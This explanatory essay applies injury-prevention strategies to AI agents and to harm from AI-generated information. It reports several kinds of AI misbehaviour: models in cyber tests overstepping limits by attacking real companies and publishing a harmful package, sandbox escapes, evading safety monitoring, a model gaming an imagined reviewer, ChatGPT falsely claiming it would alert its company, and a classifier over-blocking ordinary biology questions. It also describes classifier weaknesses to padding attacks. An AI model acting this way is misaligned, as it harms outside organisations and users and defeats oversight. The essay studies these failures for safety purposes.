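The American rule that Knight broke covers speed as well as totals. It requires brokers to block orders that are too large individually or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. The rule had applied since July 2011, a year before the accident, but Knight's program still had no limit.

In the formula *L* = *r* × *t*, a rate limit caps *r*. Suppose the shop replaces its daily limit with a limit of 20 refunds in any 60 minutes, each of at most £100. The AI agent can then lose £2,000 an hour. If an alarm brings a member of staff within 30 minutes, the loss can still be £2,000, because a fast AI agent could pay all 20 refunds in the first minute, but it cannot be more. If nobody notices until the following Monday, it can reach

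168 × £2,000 = £336,000

A rate limit therefore caps an AI agent's total number of actions if something guarantees that the agent will stop, such as a timer that shuts it down unless a person renews its permission. Without that guarantee, the limit still gives people more time to respond, which is often useful. It does little against harm that takes only one action, because an agent can delete a whole database with a single command without exceeding any sensible hourly limit.

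### The tests that reached the real internet

AI companies test how well their models can hack before releasing them. In one common exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model runs without some of its usual safeguards so that testers can see what it can do. Separation is supposed to make this safe, because the model attacks only fictional companies on computers with no internet connection.

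That separation failed in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The incidents involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, on tests all built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and the connection was open.

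In the incident with the most serious direct impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public code library, then used what the package collected to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped once it concluded they were real.

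Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The harsher September assessment finds that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group.

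Separation, in this case a working barrier between the model and the internet, would have protected the outside companies whether the model was confused or reckless. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, because the models found an open connection and did not have to break through anything.

But the isolation was nearly the only protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The company's first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access and found six in which the model had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. A failure that rare would be easy to miss in a few hundred trial runs but is likely to occur in hundreds of thousands.

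A correctly configured test environment can still fail to contain a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By contrast, the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that Kimi K3 escaped from a British test through a configuration flaw, without causing direct harm.

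Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow no internet access by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. Complete disconnection would be stronger, but it is awkward to arrange because the model usually runs on its developer's servers and the test needs a connection to them. Separation, as companies practise it today, only makes escape less likely and does not limit what happens if the model gets out.

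### Blocking individual actions

Anthropic has since added a program that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment. The program blocks each attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic ran its new live monitors on the records of the incidents, the monitors reliably detected the behaviour. A similar program that Anthropic already used in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

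These results are encouraging, but the sample was very small and the engineers knew what they were looking for. If a program that judges whether actions look dangerous wrongly approves one, that action does all of its damage, whereas a containment wall that is slightly too weak may still hold back most of the gas. As a barrier, such a program **carries over only as likelihood reduction**. A bank that rejects every refund above £100 does set a bound, because it does not have to judge whether the refund looks suspicious.

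### Changing the model, or the systems it might attack

Haddon's seventh strategy is to change the qualities of the hazard, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to train the model differently. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published the harmful package and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

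An experiment gives stronger evidence that training affects this kind of behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks with faults that let it earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model did not behave as badly before this training. Better tasks should therefore make harmful actions rarer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic checked the training environments it was using and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

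Haddon's strategy of changing a hazard's basic qualities corresponds to changing the model through training, which can at present be relied on only to make harmful actions rarer. Cutting the share of runs with harmful actions from 80 to 30 per cent is a large improvement, but an agent that does act harmfully can do as much damage in that run as before.

Project Glasswing was meant to apply the eighth strategy, making the target more resistant. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Fixing flaws was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

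That was early in the 90 days maintainers normally get, and Anthropic expected many more fixes. But some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

Each fix closes one route completely, but an attacker needs only one that is still open. In the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, the models got in through ordinary security lapses rather than complex flaws, so all the repairs made under Glasswing might not have protected those three organisations. Applied to AI, strengthening the target usually only makes harm less likely. It can cap the harm if the target has its own limit, as when a customer's bank refuses to pay out more than a fixed sum in a day, whoever asks.

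### Noticing the harm and undoing it

How much damage an AI agent does once it has started depends on how soon somebody notices. Automatic security checks at the public library that received Mythos 5's harmful package removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. At that pace, about 2,500 systems would have run it in a week.

The other incidents went unnoticed for much longer. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The fourth dated from January and was discovered in August. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had detected the intrusion. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that checked only where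 the data went would not have been misled by that claim.

Fast detection can greatly reduce the final harm, but nobody can say in advance how much an AI agent will do before the harm is detected. Applied to AI, the strategy of countering the damage therefore only makes the worst outcomes less likely, unless an automatic stop fixes both how fast the agent can act and how long it can run.

Repair works unusually well for software, because a computer can restore a deleted file exactly. Suppose the shop copies its order records every night. If the AI agent deletes or scrambles them, the shop can go back to the last good copy and lose at most a day's changes. Repair therefore **carries over as a bound** for damage to records, provided that the AI agent cannot alter the copies and somebody notices the damage while a good copy still exists. If the shop keeps only the last 30 nightly copies and a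 fault goes unnoticed from January to August, it will have no copy from before the fault.

Developers can also restore earlier versions of models. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning during training to please an imagined reviewer. For example, it left notes for "the reviewer" when no task had mentioned one. The company went back to a version from before the problem, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks. This removed what the model had learned in those three days, and the company knew how much training it was giving up.

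Rolling back is safe only if the earlier state was safe. Knight's staff rolled back seven servers by removing the new code, but the older code underneath was the cause of the loss. Rollback also cannot undo the effects of anything that has already left the system. The shop can restore its order records in a few minutes, but it has to ask the bank or the customer to return a payment, and it cannot undo the disclosure of its customer list to a stranger.

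## Applying the ten strategies to information from AI systems

An AI agent that sends a wrong payment has already done the damage. A chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous virus has done none yet, because somebody still has to grow it. Harm from information passes through a person who reads, believes or uses what a model has written. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 incidents and called the events that link an AI system to the damage the "chain of harm". For systems that only produce text, three such chains matter most:

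- *dangerous know-how*, where a model helps somebody make or do something harmful;
- *persuasion and false claims*, where a model changes what large numbers of people believe;
- *harm in long conversations*, where a model feeds a user's delusions or overlooks signs that the user is in trouble.

### From instructions to a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without teaching them any methods. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that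 is not known to cause disease.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI did seem to help a little, as its users got further through the intermediate steps. Among them, 69 per cent grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though chance could explain that difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

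The result surprised many people because leading models beat experts on written biology tests. But laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a culture sterile or recognizing unhealthy cells. The models also often recommended the wrong piece of DNA, and beginners struggle to spot that mistake. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Lack of practical skill acted as an unintended barrier between the information and the harm.

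The trial does not rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also measured average beginners, whereas the worst case depends on the most able and persistent person who tries.

Later models may weaken the barrier too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, released that June, could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. That judgement comes from the company's own assessments, and written tests had already overstated how useful models were to beginners. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer biology systems make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, people are getting better at using AI, and machines that automate laboratory work could replace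 the missing manual skill.

### Is there a dose?

Harm from information would be easier to limit if researchers knew how much damage a given amount of it does. In Hong's trial, people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Research on persuasion comes closer to measuring such a relationship. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with models instructed to change their minds about politics. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

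The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and moved opinions by 15.9 points. The number of claims alone would predict most of that difference:

(22.1 − 5.6) × 0.3 ≈ 5 of the extra 6.5 points

About 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But telling one model to invent its evidence did not make it more persuasive, so a rule against falsehoods would probably leave much of the effect in place. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained.

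These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the participants were paid to start them. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort may talk to it for weeks. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency in a given week.

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models detect such users. They wrote conversations about everyday tasks in which the user gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version put all five hints in a single message at the end, and the other spread them over 21 messages. Three mental health support workers had decided what a good response would be.

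| Models | Good response, hints together | Good response, hints scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The experiment used a scripted user and measured responses, not harm. But both versions contained the same hints, so a safeguard that counted hints would have given the same result for both. The versions differed in how the hints were spread out, and real people usually disclose trouble gradually.

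Each of Haddon's strategies has a counterpart among the measures that companies and researchers have tried:

| Strategy | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevent creation | Filter dangerous biology out of the training data |
| 2. Reduce the amount | Send risky requests to a weaker model |
| 3. Prevent release | Keep the model's weights private |
| 4. Change the rate | Limit how widely people can forward a message |
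| 5. Separate | Give sensitive help only to verified professionals |
| 6. Barrier | Software that blocks dangerous answers |
| 7. Change qualities | Train the model to respond better to distress |
| 8. Make the target resistant | Warn people about manipulation |
| 9. Counter the damage | Correct false beliefs and interrupt harmful conversations |
| 10. Repair | Withdraw a faulty version |

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

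In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep a model from learning dangerous biology. They removed documents containing suspicious terms from the training data, then trained several small models from scratch. Their strictest filter cut about 8 per cent of the documents, many of them harmless. The resulting models did badly on questions about weapons-relevant biology, but the team saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

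The knowledge was also hard to put back. Several hundred steps of retraining can usually undo other safeguards on a downloaded model, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps using 300 million pieces of text about the missing subject. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents. Filtering therefore **carries over only as a way to make harm less likely**, although it is one of the few measures that still works after a developer publishes a model.

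This strategy does not apply to persuasion. Hackenburg's models changed minds largely by producing many relevant facts, and a developer cannot remove that ability and still have a useful model.

A chatbot with a narrow job may not need to write its own replies. If it can only choose from 200 replies that people have checked, nothing users type can make it say anything else. The strategy therefore **carries over as a bound** on what the chatbot can tell people, as long as nobody lets it give replies from outside the list. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa, which researchers had designed to give prewritten replies. The company running it later added generative AI, and in May 2023 the association took Tessa offline after it gave users dieting advice.

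### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system trained to recognise risky biology questions, screens requests to Fable 5. It passes those it flags to a less capable model, which answers instead. At launch the classifier diverted almost every question about biology, including people's questions about their own test results. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, as well as research in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm.

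Diverting a request to a weaker model limits how much the user can learn from that answer. But if the classifier misses the request, Fable 5 answers with its full ability. The limit also rises as the weaker model is upgraded. It was Claude Opus 4.8 at the June launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 by August. When applied to AI, the measure therefore only reduces the likelihood of harm.

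A developer could also try to limit persuasion by capping the number of factual claims in a conversation. Based on Hackenburg's figures, cutting the number from 22 to 6 might reduce the shift in opinion by about five points. But the cap would also make a chatbot much less useful for teaching history, and a propagandist would use a model without it.

### Why release cannot be undone

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, a user can run the model without the classifier, the weaker substitute or any monitoring. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make users switch to it.

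Undoing a release would mean deleting every copy. Suppose that 1,000 people have downloaded a model and that each, when asked, has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it completely. The chance that no copy survives is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. A single surviving copy can replace all the others within hours. A chemical company that recalls a poison faces an easier task, because each bottle it gets back leaves less poison in circulation, and users cannot make more by copying a bottle.

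Know-how is even harder to withdraw, because people also remember it. After a website removes a set of instructions, past readers still know them, and news of the removal may attract new readers.

Preventing release is therefore especially valuable, as it is with bacteria. But prevention only makes release less likely, since a theft or a leak puts everything out at once. Even a delay can be valuable, because if a dangerous method stays secret for two years, people can use that time to develop a vaccine or a test.

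### Slowing the spread

A false story written by AI does most of its damage if people pass it on. Suppose that each person who receives it passes it to *R* new people on average. The first recipient leads to *R* others, they lead to *R*² more, and so on, so the expected number of people reached is

*S* = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *R* gives the same series without its first term, so *RS* = *S* − 1. When *R* is below 1, it follows that

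*S* = 1 / (1 − *R*)

| *R* | Expected reach of one starting message |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 people |
| 0.8 | 5 people |
| 0.9 | 10 people |
| 0.99 | 100 people |
| 1.2 | No limit: 32 people after ten rounds of forwarding, 225 after twenty |

When *R* is 1.2, the message can keep spreading until it runs out of people who have not seen it. A measure that lowers *R* from 1.2 to 0.8 therefore makes the message die out, while one that lowers it from 2 to 1.5 only slows the spread.

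WhatsApp tried to lower *R* by limiting forwarding. In 2018 it limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and it later extended the limit worldwide. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded more than five times. TNW's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports the company's own findings that the five-chat limit reduced forwarding by 25 per cent and that the one-chat limit reduced the number of highly forwarded messages by 70 per cent within about two weeks.

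If everyone forwards a quarter less, *R* drops below 1 only for messages whose *R* started below about 1.33. The most contagious messages, which worry people most, start above that. Because WhatsApp encrypts its messages, nobody can easily check how many of the messages that disappeared were false.

A chat can also be a group. When WhatsApp introduced the five-chat limit, a group could have 256 members, so one person could still reach 5 × 256 = 1,280 people with a single forward. If the groups were full and did not overlap, *R* would exceed 1 once more than one reader in 1,280 forwarded the message to five groups. With the one-chat limit, the threshold is one in 256. WhatsApp has since allowed groups of 1,024, which quadruples the possible reach under the same forwarding rule.

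de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the limits on real networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Compared with a limit of 256 chats, a limit of five slowed messages by up to a hundred times, but highly contagious ones still reached the whole network quickly. The basic simulation made this outcome likely, because nobody in it ever lost interest in a message. When the team added an expiry date, messages that stayed alive for 100 steps still reached more than half of the users.

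Slowing the spread of a message gives people time to respond and makes the message easier to stop by other means. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to 10.5 million tweets and found that common measures often did little alone but substantially reduced the spread of misinformation when combined.

Even when *R* is safely below 1, the formula gives an average, not a maximum. At 0.8, if forwarding is random, about 45 per cent of messages go no further than the first person, while a few reach dozens. The total also depends on the number of starting messages, *N*:

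total reach = *N* / (1 − *R*)

AI makes it easy to increase *N*. Someone who sends a million different false stories, each with an *R* of 0.8, can expect them to reach people five million times. A chatbot can also persuade its users without any forwarding, because it talks to each of them directly. Forwarding limits therefore **carry over only as likelihood reduction**, and only for false claims that spread from person to person. Slowing the rate **does not carry over** to dangerous know-how, since one reader may be enough to cause harm.

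### Keeping people and information apart

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to models with fewer restrictions on biology. This separates the most sensitive help from most people who might misuse it. However, checking credentials cannot show what a professional intends. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. An outsider could also take over a verified account.

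In long conversations, it may help to separate the user from what the model has already written. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes a small test with simulated users who had delusional ideas. During conversations, models agreed with claims that they correctly criticised when shown them alone. Luthra suspects, but has not tested, that a model is influenced by its own earlier agreement. If so, a user would get a sounder answer by starting a new conversation, but a user who is convinced has little reason to do so. Separation **carries over only as likelihood reduction** in both cases.

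### Blocking dangerous answers

Classifiers can also check answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased computation by 23.7 per cent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor first runs a lightweight check on the model's internal activity, then runs a more powerful classifier only if the exchange looks suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this adds about 1 per cent to computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic and more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break through the newer system.

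A barrier that needs so few resources is worth having on any powerful model, but its strength depends on the text it checks. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers by surrounding unsafe text with increasing amounts of harmless text. One of them, WildGuard, caught 86 per cent of the unsafe material in passages of about 250 *tokens*, or pieces of text, but only 0.09 per cent at 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. The detection rate of the most robust classifier with published figures fell from 84 to 69 per cent.

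A classifier that checks each message separately also cannot detect a danger that builds up over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes adding a second monitor that tracks the whole session. That might catch Peart's scattered hints, or a recipe requested one harmless-looking step at a time, but it would not catch a person who requests each step from a different account. Like the programs that block an AI agent's actions, these classifiers **carry over only as likelihood reduction**.

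### Changing how the model responds

Training can make a model less likely to flatter people or miss their distress. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules for conversations about delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27 to 93 per cent. Yet the later GPT-5.5 was one of the four models that met the support workers' standards in no more than 6 per cent of Peart's conversations with scattered hints. The two tests had different requirements, so their results are not directly comparable, but a company could easily pass the first and conclude that it had solved the problem.

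The Claude models' smaller drop suggests that better training is possible, though Peart and colleagues could not determine which part of the training made the difference. Even Claude Opus 5 fell short in 13 per cent of the scattered cases, so better training carries over only as a way to make failures less likely.

Someone with access to a model's weights can also change its qualities for the worse. Hackenburg and colleagues used people's reactions to earlier conversations to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

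### Warning people in advance

Even if a developer cannot make a chatbot less persuasive, a warning may make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some people a short warning before they talked to a chatbot about politics. It explained that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the conversations shifted the views of people who had not seen the warning by about 8.4 points, and those of people who had by roughly half as much. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI.

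Few safety measures are as easy to add as a warning. But people read it immediately before the conversation and gave their opinions immediately afterward, so the experiments do not show whether the protection lasts. They also do not show whether warned people resist even a chatbot that is trying to correct a false belief.

A warning helped shoppers much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an electronic book, after secretly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22 per cent chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61 per cent did. When the researchers warned people and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored", 56 per cent still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps voters discount an argument once they learn it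 is one-sided, but shoppers may still want to read a book they know is sponsored.

Researchers also disagree about the side effects of warnings. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) found that fact-checks and advice on judging the media made people doubt accurate information as well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which people who practised on weakened examples of manipulation became better at telling reliable material from unreliable, without becoming distrustful in general. Practice may work better than general warnings, but most of those experiments used posts and articles, not conversations.

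A warning that halves the average effect of a message leaves the other half, and some people will ignore the warning. Applied to information from AI systems, increasing people's resistance therefore only reduces the likelihood of harm. Against dangerous know-how, resistance has to be physical, such as vaccination against a known virus.

### Correcting, interrupting and withdrawing

Salvi and colleagues also tested the effect of telling people afterwards which books were sponsored. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed this information and offered the choice again. Among participants who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points.

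Interrupting a harmful conversation could prevent more harm, if somebody notices in time. In May 2025, nearly a month of conversation with ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had made world-changing discoveries. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts, more than a million words long, and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it replied, falsely, that it would alert the company.

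The best form of interruption is unclear. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that intervening during a conversation could reduce how much chatbots amplify delusional language. In Luthra's test, telling the model to be honest produced a frank answer, but within a few turns the model was agreeing with the user again. Here too, the strategy of countering damage only makes harm less likely.

A company can also withdraw a model that harms people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. Withdrawal **carries over as a bound** on further exposure to that version, provided the company has never published the weights. It does not undo beliefs that users have already formed, and repair **does not carry over** at all to know-how that people have already learned.

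Withdrawal can also be unpopular with the people it is meant to protect. Lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o intensified users' delusions and suicidal thoughts (*DelusionEval*, 2026). When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.
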